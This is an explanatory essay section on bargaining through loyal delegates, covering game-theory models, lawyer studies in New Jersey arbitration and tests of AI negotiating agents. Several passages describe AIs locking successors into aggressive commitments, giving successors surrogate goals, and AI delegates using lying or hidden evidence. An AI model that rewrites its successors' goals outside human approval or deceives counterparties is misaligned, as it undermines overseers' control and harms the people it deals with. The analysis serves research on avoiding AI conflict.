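A delegate can find a good trade only if it knows what its principal cares about, and people keep secrets from agents they don't trust. A buyer who wants a boat before summer may say so to a delegate that works for nobody else, but has reason to keep quiet with one supplied by the marketplace. If the buyer does, early delivery never comes up. Trust also makes unwelcome advice easier to accept. Overconfident litigants might settle if each heard a sober estimate of its chances from an adviser on its own side.

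A competent advocate will also point out any offer that is better for its government than the expected result of a war, and will warn most urgently about a war that could destroy that government.

But this doesn't settle how good a deal to hold out for. In the dispute between countries A and B, A didn't know B's war costs, and its best demand carried a 30% chance of war. A loyal adviser would recommend that gamble and help A exaggerate its strength and hide its weaknesses. Delegates that treat every disclosure as harmful to their principals would lose the candour that helped people in laboratory experiments do better than the theory allows. Loyalty may therefore improve communication between a principal and its delegate while worsening it between the two delegates.

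### Two games that loyal delegates lose

Suppose two companies are in a race, and each must choose to slow down or speed up. If both slow down, each earns 3. If both speed up, each earns 1. If only one speeds up, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. A loyal delegate for either company speeds up, because this earns 5 instead of 3 against a rival that slows down, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that speeds up. With two loyal delegates, each company therefore earns 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

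Less loyal delegates would serve both companies better. Suppose each delegate gave the rival's earnings 70% as much weight as its own company's. Against a rival that slows down, slowing down would then be worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 to the delegate, and speeding up only 5. Slowing down would also be worth more against a rival that speeds up, so both would slow down and each company would earn 3. But neither company would want to send such a delegate, because a fully loyal one earns its company more whatever delegate the rival sends. The companies therefore face the same dilemma when they choose their delegates.

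Suppose two delegates have to divide 100, and each makes one final demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each principal receives what its delegate demanded. Otherwise both principals receive nothing. If both principals have ordered their delegates to demand 60, the demands add up to 120 and both get nothing.

This can happen even without such orders. Suppose each delegate can demand either 60 or 40, and thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will settle for 40. Demanding 60 is then worth 45 on average, which is better than a certain 40. So both delegates demand 60, and their principals get nothing. More loyalty would not help in either game, because loyal delegates in the race can foresee the bad result and still can't avoid it, and each delegate in the division is already taking a reasonable gamble on a good result.

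### Delegation games

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) give a general account of games in which each principal hands its decisions to one delegate and the delegates then play against each other. Control fails when a delegate doesn't act on its principal's preferences. Cooperation fails when the delegates reach a poor joint outcome, even if each one does what its principal wants.

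Their example is a pair of self-driving cars that each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront, but if both take the same road, each loses 3 points on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3 each. If one had taken the beachfront, the total would have been 8 instead of 6. If a passenger preferred the sea view, control has failed as well, because the car did not act on its passenger's preference.

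Sourbut and colleagues split each problem into a question of preferences and a question of skill, which gives four measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | A delegate's preferences with its principal's | They are identical |
| Individual capability | What a delegate achieves with the best and worst it could do, given how the others act | It always makes the best reply |
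| Collective alignment | The delegates' preferences with one another | They are identical |
| Collective capability | The delegates' joint result with the worst equilibrium and the best possible result | They reach the best possible result |

Two sets of preferences are put on a common scale before they are compared, because multiplying every score by ten changes the numbers without changing any choice. Loyal advocacy corresponds to a perfect score on individual alignment, one of the four measures. Any one of these measures can take any value while the other three stay the same, so a delegate can be perfectly loyal and skilful and still fail completely at cooperation.

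Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average result can fall below the best possible one:

loss ≤ misalignment + r × [mistakes + (1 − C) × (best result − worst equilibrium)] + remainder

The misalignment term is zero when every delegate shares its principal's preferences, and the mistakes term is zero when every delegate makes its best reply. C is the delegates' collective capability, and r converts the delegates' scores into the principals' scores. The remainder allows for delegates that in effect give some principals more weight than others.

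In the race between the two companies, the delegates are perfectly loyal, make no mistakes and score outcomes just as their companies do, so only the cooperation term remains. The companies average 3 in the best outcome and 1 in equilibrium, so their average loss is at most (1 − C) × 2. If the delegates don't cooperate at all (C = 0), the limit is 2 per company, and the companies lose exactly that much. If C is one half, the average loss is at most 1 per company.

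The loss can be much larger in other games. In one, each company earns 99 if both slow down and 1 if both speed up. A company that speeds up alone earns 100 and leaves the other with 0. Loyal delegates would both speed up, so each company would earn 1 instead of 99, losing 98 of the 100 points between the best and worst scores. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to total, even with perfect control and only one equilibrium. They also prove that nearly identical preferences don't prevent this, and that in some games small mistakes can turn an ideal result into almost the worst one.

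Delegates with perfect scores on loyalty, skill and cooperation are guaranteed to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without making it worse for another. That outcome may not have the largest combined gain, because the delegates might favour one side's gains over the other's. This probably matters less to rivals than to partners, since rivals have no agreed way of adding up their gains. But if the delegates always favoured the same side, the other side would soon stop trusting them, even if they cooperated well.

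Sourbut and colleagues also simulated small random games and found that the principals did better on average as any of the four measures rose. The simulations did not use real AI systems. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in games with only about ten outcomes. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from observed behaviour, because measuring capability requires knowing how the delegates would do both alone and together. A company could therefore test its delegate for loyalty and learn little about how well it would do with a rival's delegate.

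Delegates may be able to cooperate while remaining perfectly loyal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes a known solution to the prisoner's dilemma for representatives that can see each other's instructions. Each company instructs its delegate to slow down if the rival's instruction is identical to its own, and otherwise to speed up. If both do this, each earns 3. If one company changed its instruction, the rival's delegate would speed up, and the company would earn at most 1. This requires each side to verify that the other delegate will follow the instructions it shows, which is easier to imagine with software than with a human agent, who might have a private understanding with the client.

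The same approach doesn't settle the division of 100. Both sides in the race prefer slowing down together to speeding up together, but in the division one side prefers 60–40 and the other 40–60, so they would write different conditional instructions.

### Sending someone tougher than yourself

A principal may gain by sending a delegate that would refuse deals the principal would accept. Economists call this strategic delegation. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars. If the seller knows this, the buyer can't credibly promise to pay no more than 16,000, because the buyer would rather pay 17,000 than lose the house. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised at most 16,000 dollars and can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this too, the seller must choose between 16,000 and no sale. Schelling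 argues that bargaining strength often comes from "the power to bind oneself". Wealth, intelligence and skill in debate can even be handicaps, because a sophisticated negotiator finds it harder to look truly stubborn.

Schelling identified two ways an agent can make a bargainer's commitments more credible. The agent may have instructions that the other side can see and that are hard to change, or it may have different incentives from the principal. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents. AI delegates could offer both advantages cheaply. A principal could lock a delegate's instructions until a certain date, and a supplier whose delegates handle thousands of negotiations would have a reputation at stake in each one.

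The seller can use the same tactic and send an agent who must get 19,000. Suppose the seller would really accept 15,000, and two flexible agents would agree on 17,500, giving each side a gain of 2,500. If only one side sends a tough agent, that side gains 4,000 and the other gains 1,000. If both do, there is no sale. Either side does better with a tough agent if it thinks the chance that the other will send one is below 60%. In the equilibrium where both are uncertain, each sends a tough agent 60% of the time. The sale fails 36% of the time, and each side gains 1,600 on average instead of 2,500.

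Strategic delegation can also make cooperation easier. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that when everyone knows the contracts between principals and their agents, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium. In the division of 100, for example, each principal could promise its delegate a fixed bonus for getting at least 50. A delegate that demanded 60 would take a risk for no extra reward, so both would demand 50. The contracts must be public, because a secret bonus for getting 60 would restore the problem. Since 60–40 and 40–60 are also Pareto-optimal, the principals can still disagree about which outcome to aim for.

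Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023) also gives some reason for optimism. In its model, a party can commit itself because conceding is costly, and how firmly it can commit depends on what the parties demand. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. As concessions become very costly, the model predicts a single division, with the parties' gains in a fixed proportion. Delay is possible in other equilibria. This suggests that a contest of commitments does the least damage between parties that know each other well, and new AI delegates may not know each other well.

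### Commitments that collide

Schelling also considered what happens when the parties bargain by letter and every signed offer is final. One party may sign a demand for 19,000 while the other's limit of 16,000 is still in the post. Both are then bound to incompatible terms, so there is no sale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes the same danger in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

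Each AI could promise to back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. This could resolve the conflict, but it would also give a rival that could see the promise a reason to make a high demand and wait. Each AI might therefore keep its commitment unconditional to avoid exploitation.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who works at the center, developed this into a general account in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). In the model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, go through two phases. Before bargaining, each can make credible commitments, gather or refuse information about the other's commitments, and prepare by thinking or by developing better ways to commit. Bargaining starts when both know the exact procedure, or program, that each has committed to. They then announce their demands and what they will do if they fail to agree. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and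 Bob one for 70%, both carry out their threats.

Alice can use a conditional program, which might demand everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than 50% and fight if they disagree. She may also choose not to look at Bob's commitments, because if he knows she can't see them, he gains nothing by rushing to make an aggressive one. Schelling made a similar observation about the party who can't receive messages. But Bob may stop looking for the same reason, and then neither side can see in advance that their commitments conflict.

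In this model nobody has private information and every commitment is credible, which rules out Fearon's two main explanations for war. Fighting is still possible because the AIs don't know each other's strategies in advance, and their expectations may not match. The trouble is that the parties can bind themselves too easily, whereas in Fearon's commitment problem they can't bind themselves to keep a deal. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the AIs reach an equilibrium, an assumption that models with more optimistic results depend on heavily. The model shows how fighting could happen but doesn't estimate how often it would.

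### Making failure cheaper

Rivals who can't agree on how to divide something may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to disagree. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in how the representatives play that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the representatives would otherwise have played.

In one example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an oil-rich desert. Each country can demand the desert or give it up, with or without an army. If both demand it with an army, the result is a devastating war. Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both will raise one. The two parliaments delegate the decision to expert commissions and tell them to do what is best for their country. Both commissions are loyal and skilled, but both may still demand the desert, which would lead to war.

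The parliaments can improve on this by jointly instructing their commissions not to raise an army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice as before under different labels, so they should make the same decisions. If Aliceland's commission would have demanded the desert and Bobbesia's would have yielded, that still happens. If both would have demanded it, two leaders arrive in the desert without soldiers and there is no war. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would be invaded.

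An ordinary compromise is harder to reach, because a country that expects the other to yield will reject an equal split, but each country can accept the joint instruction whatever it expects the other to do. Oesterheld and Conitzer need only two assumptions about the commissions: they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way.

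The instruction to keep treating a harmless clash as a war is essential. Suppose A and B agree that, if talks over the territory worth 100 fail, they will hold a lottery that gives it to A with a 60% chance, the same as A's chance of winning the war. Failure then gives them 60 and 40 on average, instead of the 40 and 20 they would expect from war. If the delegates took this into account, A would accept nothing below 60, though it would have accepted 41 under the threat of war. To leave bargaining power unchanged, each delegate has to make the same demands and concessions as it would if war were still the alternative. A delegate under binding instructions can do this more easily than a principal who knows that the danger has gone.

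The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a version of this idea simulated conflict, in which the parties honour the result of a simulated war. It also proposes surrogate goals, in which an AI, before negotiating, gives its successor a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. For example, the successor might care slightly more about preserving a worthless statue than a factory. A rival seeking concessions would then threaten the statue. The successor gives in exactly as often as it would have to a threat against the factory, but if the rival carries out the threat, the factory survives.

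Principals who negotiate for themselves can't just decide to dread a harmless outcome. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for ways to help them. It uses the game of Chicken, in which each player dares or swerves. If both dare, they crash and each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Making the crash milder would encourage both players to dare. Payments between the players can't produce a safe improvement either, because every other outcome already totals 6, the highest possible.

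An outsider can make one possible. Each player writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they agree in advance to carry out those choices unless that would mean a crash. If both write "dare", they instead choose a safe outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to whoever has bought a security from them. This leaves each with −9, as in a real crash, so their incentives haven't changed. In the equilibrium where each dares one time in six, they owe the payment one time in 36, so the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players split the sale price, and their expected total rises from about 5.33 to 6. The buyer profits when both sides dare, so the scheme has to assume that the buyer can't influence play. It also assumes that money can compensate for the stakes, which is far more plausible in a commercial dispute than in a war.

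Parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for AIs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. One principal gets 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, and the other's payoffs are reversed. Both get 1 from a third slot, and nothing if the assistants don't agree. Each assistant expects the other to yield and insists on its own principal's favourite, so no meeting takes place. A renegotiation program makes the same demand, but if the demands clash and the other side has a compatible program, both switch to the third slot.

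They prove that, under certain assumptions, each party prefers to use such programs and is then guaranteed at least the worst result it could get from any efficient deal, which is 1 in the meeting example. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, illustrate the guarantee with two countries that either divide territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. Neither does worse than if it had given up the whole territory. This minimum is low, but raising it would create a bad incentive. If failed talks gave each country 50, either could demand everything at no risk. With a minimum of zero, a country that demands everything and is refused does no better than if it had conceded.

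### When the improvement fails

Safe Pareto improvements can fail because a party refuses to take part, or bargains harder against those who do. A party may also increase its demands because a failed negotiation would now do less harm, much as insurance can make people careless. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that parties should join only if the other side's demands would be the same without their participation. This condition may not be enough, because an AI that demands 60% whether or not its rival joins might have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the rival would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the rival should object.

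The parties may also propose different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. In simulations on many random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements available much more often but also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because money can move the gains from one side to the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result limits this problem, but it assumes that the parties choose their programs at the same time, can verify exactly how the other's program would respond in other situations, and don't expect punishment for being willing to renegotiate.

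Early decisions can rule out a safe Pareto improvement. The center gives the example of developers who sensibly forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war killed the people who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. An AI might also make a crude, irreversible commitment before considering any alternative. In the center's informal experience, current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

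Two of Fearon's obstacles also arise again when the improvement replaces a war. If A loses the lottery, it gets nothing, while fighting would still give it 40 on average, so something has to make A accept the result. The center mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent, which also depended on the losing army going home. The parties must also agree on the odds. DiGiovanni doesn't expect private information to change much about remedies of this kind, but this seems too optimistic for simulated wars. An accurate simulation of the Russo-Japanese War would have needed the plans that Japan had to keep secret.

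### Positions and interests

Whether loyalty helps also depends on whether the delegate is loyal to its principal's position or to its interests. A position is what a principal says it will accept, and an interest is the reason it wants a deal. Suppose the seller of the boat tells a delegate to accept no less than 90 and the buyer tells another to pay no more than 70, but the seller would really take 60 and the buyer would pay 100. Delegates loyal to the stated positions will report an impasse, while delegates loyal to the interests can agree on 80 and may discover that the buyer would pay more for early delivery.

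| What the delegates can do | The race between two companies | The division of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out fixed positions | Orders to speed up leave each company with 1 | Orders to demand 60 leave both with nothing |
| Serve interests, without binding themselves | Each company earns 1 | A deal is likely, since any share is better than nothing |
| Serve interests, and bind themselves unconditionally | Each company still earns 1 | A delegate that binds itself alone can get 60; if both do so, both get nothing |
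| Serve interests, and make commitments that depend on the other's | Each company can earn 3 | They can make failure less costly, but may still disagree about shares |

Loyalty to a side's interests therefore prevents impasses caused by careless or outdated instructions, but not those caused by conflicting interests or by gambling on the other side's weakness. Aliceland's commission, for example, could still start a war even though it was told to do what was best for the country.

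Principals also have a reason to prefer positions. If a rival knows that a delegate will accept any share better than nothing, it can demand 60 and leave the delegate with 40. Schelling's buyer did better with an agent who was not allowed to pay 17,000, and a client who hires a combative lawyer may be reasoning the same way. The advantage disappears when the other side does the same.

A delegate that looks past its instructions may also misjudge the interests behind them. The seller who insists on 90 may be bluffing, or may have promised a relative never to sell the boat cheaply. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, delegates did better than advisers and coaches because people did not intervene. People who kept control often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions with their relationships in mind. Some of those changes may have been mistakes, but others may have reflected interests that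 the scoring left out. Researchers usually test delegates with a goal fixed in advance. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, gives AI agents a set payoff and compares their bargaining with the theoretical equilibrium. This is a good test of skill, but not of whether a delegate would understand what its principal wanted.

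## What happened when people sent human advocates?

Lawyers, estate agents and union negotiators worked as loyal delegates long before AI could. Researchers have measured what happens when one side sends an advocate and when both do. Some of the best data come from pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police officers and firefighters.

### Lawyers in New Jersey pay disputes

From 1978 to 1995, a New Jersey town and its police or fire union normally went to final-offer arbitration if they had not agreed on pay 60 days before their contract expired. Each side proposed a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) assumes that the arbitrator decides what rise would be reasonable and then picks the closer offer. If the town offers 2% and the union asks for 6%, an arbitrator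 who thinks 3.5% is fair picks the town's offer, and one who thinks 4.5% is fair picks the union's. A lawyer who moves the arbitrator's opinion by one percentage point can therefore decide the case.

Suppose a lawyer shifts the expected award by *a* percent of the wage bill when the other side has no lawyer, and charges a fee of *x* percent of the wage bill. If *a* is 4 and *x* is 1, the results compared with a dispute without lawyers are as follows.

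| | Union has no lawyer | Union hires a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Town has no lawyer | Town 0, union 0 | Town −4, union +3 |
| Town hires a lawyer | Town +3, union −4 | Town −1, union −1 |

If the town has no lawyer, the union gains 3 by hiring one. If the town has one, the union loses 1 with a lawyer and 4 without. The union therefore hires a lawyer in either case, and so does the town. The lawyers' effects cancel out, so each side pays 1 for the award it would have got if neither had hired one. Two loyal delegates in a race face the same prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever *a* is larger than *x*.

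Ashenfelter and colleagues examined 814 cases. The union won 59% of them when neither side had a lawyer, 81% when only the union had one and 29% when only the town did. When both had lawyers, the union won 55%, which is not significantly different from 59%. With the offers held constant, a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points, so the advantage was not simply a result of parties with lawyers making more modest offers.

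The fees were small compared with what a lawyer could win. A permanent 1% rise was worth perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 dollars for each officer, while a lawyer typically cost the union about 5,000 dollars a case and the town up to 15,000. Ashenfelter and colleagues calculate that hiring a lawyer was worth the fee for either side even in a unit of five to ten employees. When both sides hired one, they could spend a total of 20,000 dollars and barely change either side's odds of winning.

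Lawyers may have turned down weak cases, which would make them look more effective than they were. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this matters less in pay disputes than in disputes about past events, because a lawyer can improve a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. A few studies that offered lawyers to people at random also tended to find that lawyers helped. The data are more seriously limited on the question of agreement. Every dispute had already reached an arbitrator, so the data show how lawyers affected the award and its cost, but not whether they made settlements rarer.

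Lawyers became more common over time. Both sides had one in only 30% of cases in 1978 but in 67% from 1990 to 1995, and by the end each side used a lawyer about 90% of the time. The towns had started well behind the unions. They may have been slow to learn how much going without lawyers hurt them, or they may have held back in the hope that the unions would do the same. Any such restraint did not last, even though towns and unions have long relationships, which in theory make cooperation easier. Some union contracts send certain grievances to a faster form of arbitration that usually bars lawyers and sets no precedent.

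In the early years, lawyers also helped both sides. From 1978 to 1983, towns with lawyers offered over half a percentage point more than towns without them, when the two sides' offers were typically two to three points apart. Ashenfelter and colleagues infer that the lawyers corrected their clients' unrealistic hopes. The effect disappeared after 1983, and the unions' lawyers never had a measurable effect of this kind. Perhaps the towns had learned what arbitrators would accept and no longer needed the advice, but each side still needed a lawyer to match the other's. A realistic AI adviser might likewise help most when its clients are new to a kind of dispute.

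### The same pattern in other disputes

Ashenfelter and colleagues found similar results in three earlier studies of other disputes. In the table, "this party" means the union, the plaintiff or the mother.

| Dispute | Result for this party | Neither has a lawyer | Only this party has one | Only the other party has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations over dismissed workers, 1979–1982 | Union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
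| Arbitration of civil claims in Pittsburgh | Share of the claim awarded to the plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Child custody in two California counties, 1984–1985 | Mother gets custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

The Pittsburgh figures give a rough estimate of whether a lawyer was worth the fee, traditionally a third of the plaintiff's award. Against a defendant without a lawyer, a plaintiff keeps about 55% of the claim after paying a lawyer, compared with 60% without one. Against a defendant with a lawyer, the plaintiff keeps 43% with a lawyer and 24% without. Plaintiffs therefore needed lawyers mainly as protection against the defendant's lawyer, and would have done better if neither side had hired one than if both had.

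The custody figures are the weakest evidence of the three. Nearly all the mothers wanted custody, but the fathers who hired lawyers may have been the ones who wanted it too, in which case the figures would exaggerate what their lawyers achieved. The figures on dismissed workers allow for differences between arbitrators, so the lawyers' advantage in those cases did not come mainly from picking friendly ones.

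### Do advocates cause impasses?

Experiments on property sales test more directly whether advocates make agreement less likely. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* (Bazerman, Neale and colleagues, 1992) compared sales negotiated with an agent, with a mediator and with no intermediary. Negotiations with an agent led to higher prices but also ended in impasse more often. A mediator did not affect the price.

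A commission could help explain both of the agent's effects. If the seller of the boat must keep 60 after paying an agent 6% of the price, the boat has to sell for about 64. A buyer who would pay at most 62 is then lost, although buyer and seller could have traded directly. Another study by Bazerman and colleagues found that agents' commissions were a smaller percentage of the price when the bargaining zone was narrower. Agents may therefore give up part of their fee to save a deal, but the fee still comes out of the surplus.

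People who bargain face to face in the laboratory reach nearly all the worthwhile deals, as McGinn and colleagues found, but bargaining outside it often breaks down. In *Bargaining through Agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) argue that the difference arises because people in the real world usually bargain through agents. When agents replaced principals in their experiment, the parties lost substantially more of the possible gains.

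A later experiment found less difference. Lingo, Fisher and McGinn (2012), in *Negotiation Processes As Sources of (And Solutions To) Interorganizational Conflict*, had 108 people negotiate five issues between a town council and a logging company. Some negotiated for themselves, some as the agent of a three-person team, and some together with their whole team. The three arrangements did not differ significantly in the size of the joint gain or in how evenly the parties shared it. With only 34 negotiations, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

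People who negotiated for themselves usually settled on a shared, cooperative approach. When agents negotiated with each other, the most common pattern was for one to explain their side's priorities and look for a deal that suited both sides while the other haggled. Agents also reported slightly less trust in each other than individuals did. Lingo and colleagues think the agents were caught between getting on with each other and satisfying the teams that had sent them, and cite earlier findings that agents use threats and pressure to show their concern for the people they represent.

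### When the agent knows the client's limit

An advocate who knows the worst price a client would accept can affect a sale by revealing it. American estate agents who helped buyers find houses traditionally represented the seller legally, and had to tell the seller whatever the buyer revealed. Buyers later began to hire their own agents, who had to keep such information secret. *Optimal Agency Relationships in Search Markets* (Curran and Schrag, 2000) compares the two arrangements in a model where the seller makes each buyer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

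An agent who leaks how much a buyer would pay can save a deal. Suppose the boat's seller needs 60, half of all buyers value it at 100 and the rest value it at 70. A seller who can't tell them apart will ask for 100, because gaining 40 half the time averages 20, while asking for 70 brings a certain gain of only 10. Half the sales then fail. If an agent reveals what each buyer would pay, the seller asks for 70 from those who value the boat at 70, and every sale goes through.

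But a leak can also lose a deal. A seller who hears that a buyer is keen may raise the price beyond what even that buyer will pay. Buyers who expect leaks may also tell their agents less, which makes it harder for the agents to find them a suitable house. Curran and Schrag show that total gains can be larger either when agents leak buyers' secrets or when they keep them. Field studies found that sales went through faster when agents kept the secrets. In the model, faster sales mean larger total gains, as long as the agents who keep secrets are at least as good at finding houses as those who leak them.

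### Lawyers with a reputation for cooperating

Gilson and Mnookin argued in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that lawyers, instead of pressing their client's case as hard as they can, could help clients cooperate when the clients would not trust each other. In their example, Able and Baker dispute 100 dollars, and each knows some facts that would hurt their own case. Each can disclose everything or hide the damaging facts, and hiding them forces the other to spend 15 dollars to uncover some of them. If both disclose, each gets 50. If both hide, each gets 35. If only one hides, that party gets 70 and the other gets 15, which is 30 minus the cost of the search. Each therefore does better by hiding, whatever the other does.

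Able and Baker will probably never sue each other again, so neither has a reputation to protect, but their lawyers will face each other and other lawyers many times. A lawyer with a valuable reputation for openness would lose it by hiding evidence for one client. By hiring such a lawyer, Able makes a promise not to hide evidence that Baker can believe. The promise is believable because the lawyer would refuse an order to hide evidence even if obeying would earn the client 20 dollars more, which means the lawyer is not a perfectly loyal advocate once the case has begun.

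The Sedona Conference's *The Case for Cooperation*, a statement from a legal research body, argues that lawyers can be candid about electronic records, which are expensive to search, and still advocate zealously. This is right if hiding evidence hurts the client more than it helps, for instance because a court punishes it. But in Able and Baker's game, hiding evidence benefits the client, so candor conflicts with zealous advocacy.

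Gilson and Mnookin identified two ways cooperation can break down. Lawyers may prolong a dispute together because they profit from it, or a client may persuade a cooperative lawyer to turn aggressive. They found cooperation among some leading family lawyers in California, while commercial litigators had a reputation for growing more combative. They thought the difference depended partly on the size of the legal market and on how clients and firms reward lawyers. Nearly two decades later, Marcus wrote in *Cooperation and Litigation* (2013) that American litigators might be less cooperative than ever. He contrasted the United States with Germany, where the civil courts work cooperatively and reach judgments quickly and cheaply.

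Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested whether people cooperate more when they act through agents, using 86 Harvard Law School students playing for real money. Each student chose a lawyer to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them. One lawyer always cooperated, the "gladiator" never did, and a third followed whatever mixture of moves the student specified. Clients earned $5 each if both lawyers were cooperative and $3 each if both were gladiators. When a gladiator met a cooperative lawyer, the gladiator's client earned $7 and the other client earned $1.

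Of the 40 students who chose a lawyer without the option to change, 17.5% chose the cooperative one. The other 46 could change lawyers before play began if their cooperative lawyer met an uncooperative one. This rule removed the risk of being exploited, so 76.1% of them chose the cooperative lawyer. The share of cooperative moves was 39% in the first group and 80.4% in the second, but the second figure is based on the students' first choices. All nine students whose cooperative lawyer met an uncooperative one switched, six to the gladiator and three to a mixture. Counting these switches, about 64% of the second group's moves were cooperative.

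The rule therefore also reduced cooperation by letting people drop a cooperative lawyer. It still increased cooperation overall because it persuaded so many more people to choose one in the first place. Croson and Mnookin call their conditions demanding. Everyone knew each lawyer's reputation, changing lawyers was free, and nobody could change once play had started. Real litigation rarely meets all three conditions.

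### What carries over to AI delegates

An AI delegate would be much easier to hire than a lawyer, so the shift that took more than a decade in New Jersey could happen much faster. It would probably also do less damage. If the fee in the New Jersey example falls from 1 to 0, each side ends up with 0 when both hire lawyers, the same as when neither does. But costs won't stay low if spending more buys a better result, because, as Ashenfelter and colleagues point out, each side will then keep spending until an extra dollar brings in only a dollar more. Rivals could spend this way on computing power and waste as much as they once spent on lawyers.

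The speed of AI delegates would also change the incentives. Arbitration in New Jersey often took a year or longer, so a side that hired a lawyer first could benefit for months before the other responded. Ashenfelter and colleagues argue that the dilemma could not exist if the other side responded at once. A rival could start its own AI delegate within minutes, so going first would bring little advantage if both sides could get equally good delegates.

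AI delegates don't get tired, and they have no careers to advance by prolonging a dispute or acting tough, but their suppliers may have similar motives. A supplier that charges by use earns more from longer talks, and one that competes for customers may want its delegates to look tough. A supplier that serves both sides may also know both sides' limits. The evidence from house sales suggests it should keep those limits secret, even though a leak would sometimes save a deal.

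A lawyer may refuse on principle to mislead the other side, but an AI delegate may do whatever the person it represents allows. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* describes an inventory of negotiating tactics, including lying, withholding information and emotional manipulation. Researchers can use the inventory to measure which tactics people endorse, and people can use it to set limits on the software that negotiates for them. If the other side could verify those limits, the limits might work like a lawyer's reputation for openness.

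An AI delegate's reputation could be more reliable than a lawyer's, because copies of one model with the same instructions would behave much alike. Changing delegates would also cost almost nothing, which meets one of the conditions that made cooperation attractive to the Harvard students. But the students could not change lawyers after play began. A principal who can secretly rewrite an AI delegate's instructions could start with a cooperative delegate, wait for the other side to disclose its evidence, and then order the delegate to hide the principal's evidence. The delegate's reputation is therefore worth little unless the other side can verify that the principal has locked the instructions until the talks end.

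## How well do AI delegates bargain, and do people let them?

Companies already let AI delegates bargain for them. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the firms that use them to negotiate with suppliers, and the AI company Anthropic has let AI agents trade its employees' belongings with each other on the employees' behalf. Researchers have tested such delegates against each other, against people and against the best play that game theory predicts. The delegates reached deals easily, but often gave away information or money that the people they represented wanted to keep. People who could choose between kinds of help mostly wanted to make the final decision themselves.

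### A tournament of negotiating agents

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a tournament between AI negotiators, with instructions written by 278 entrants from more than 40 countries. The entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, entered agents in a preliminary round over a used table, and revised their instructions after seeing the results. In the final, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair negotiation was only about price, while the other two covered several issues that the parties could trade against each other. Every agent met every other agent twice. The two rounds involved 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations, and the figures are slightly higher in the version published in 2026. The design follows the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which computer programs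 played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and "nice" programs did best.

Vaccaro and colleagues measured how much value each agent claimed, how much it created with the other side, how satisfied the other side was and how many turns the talks took. They also had an AI model rate every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and interest in the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs).

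Warm agents claimed and created more value than cold ones and left the other side more satisfied, because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and had no advantage in creating value. Dominant agents took a larger share of the deals they made but reached impasse more often. Negotiations with more questions, thanks and positive language were more likely to end in agreement, and longer ones were more likely to end in impasse.

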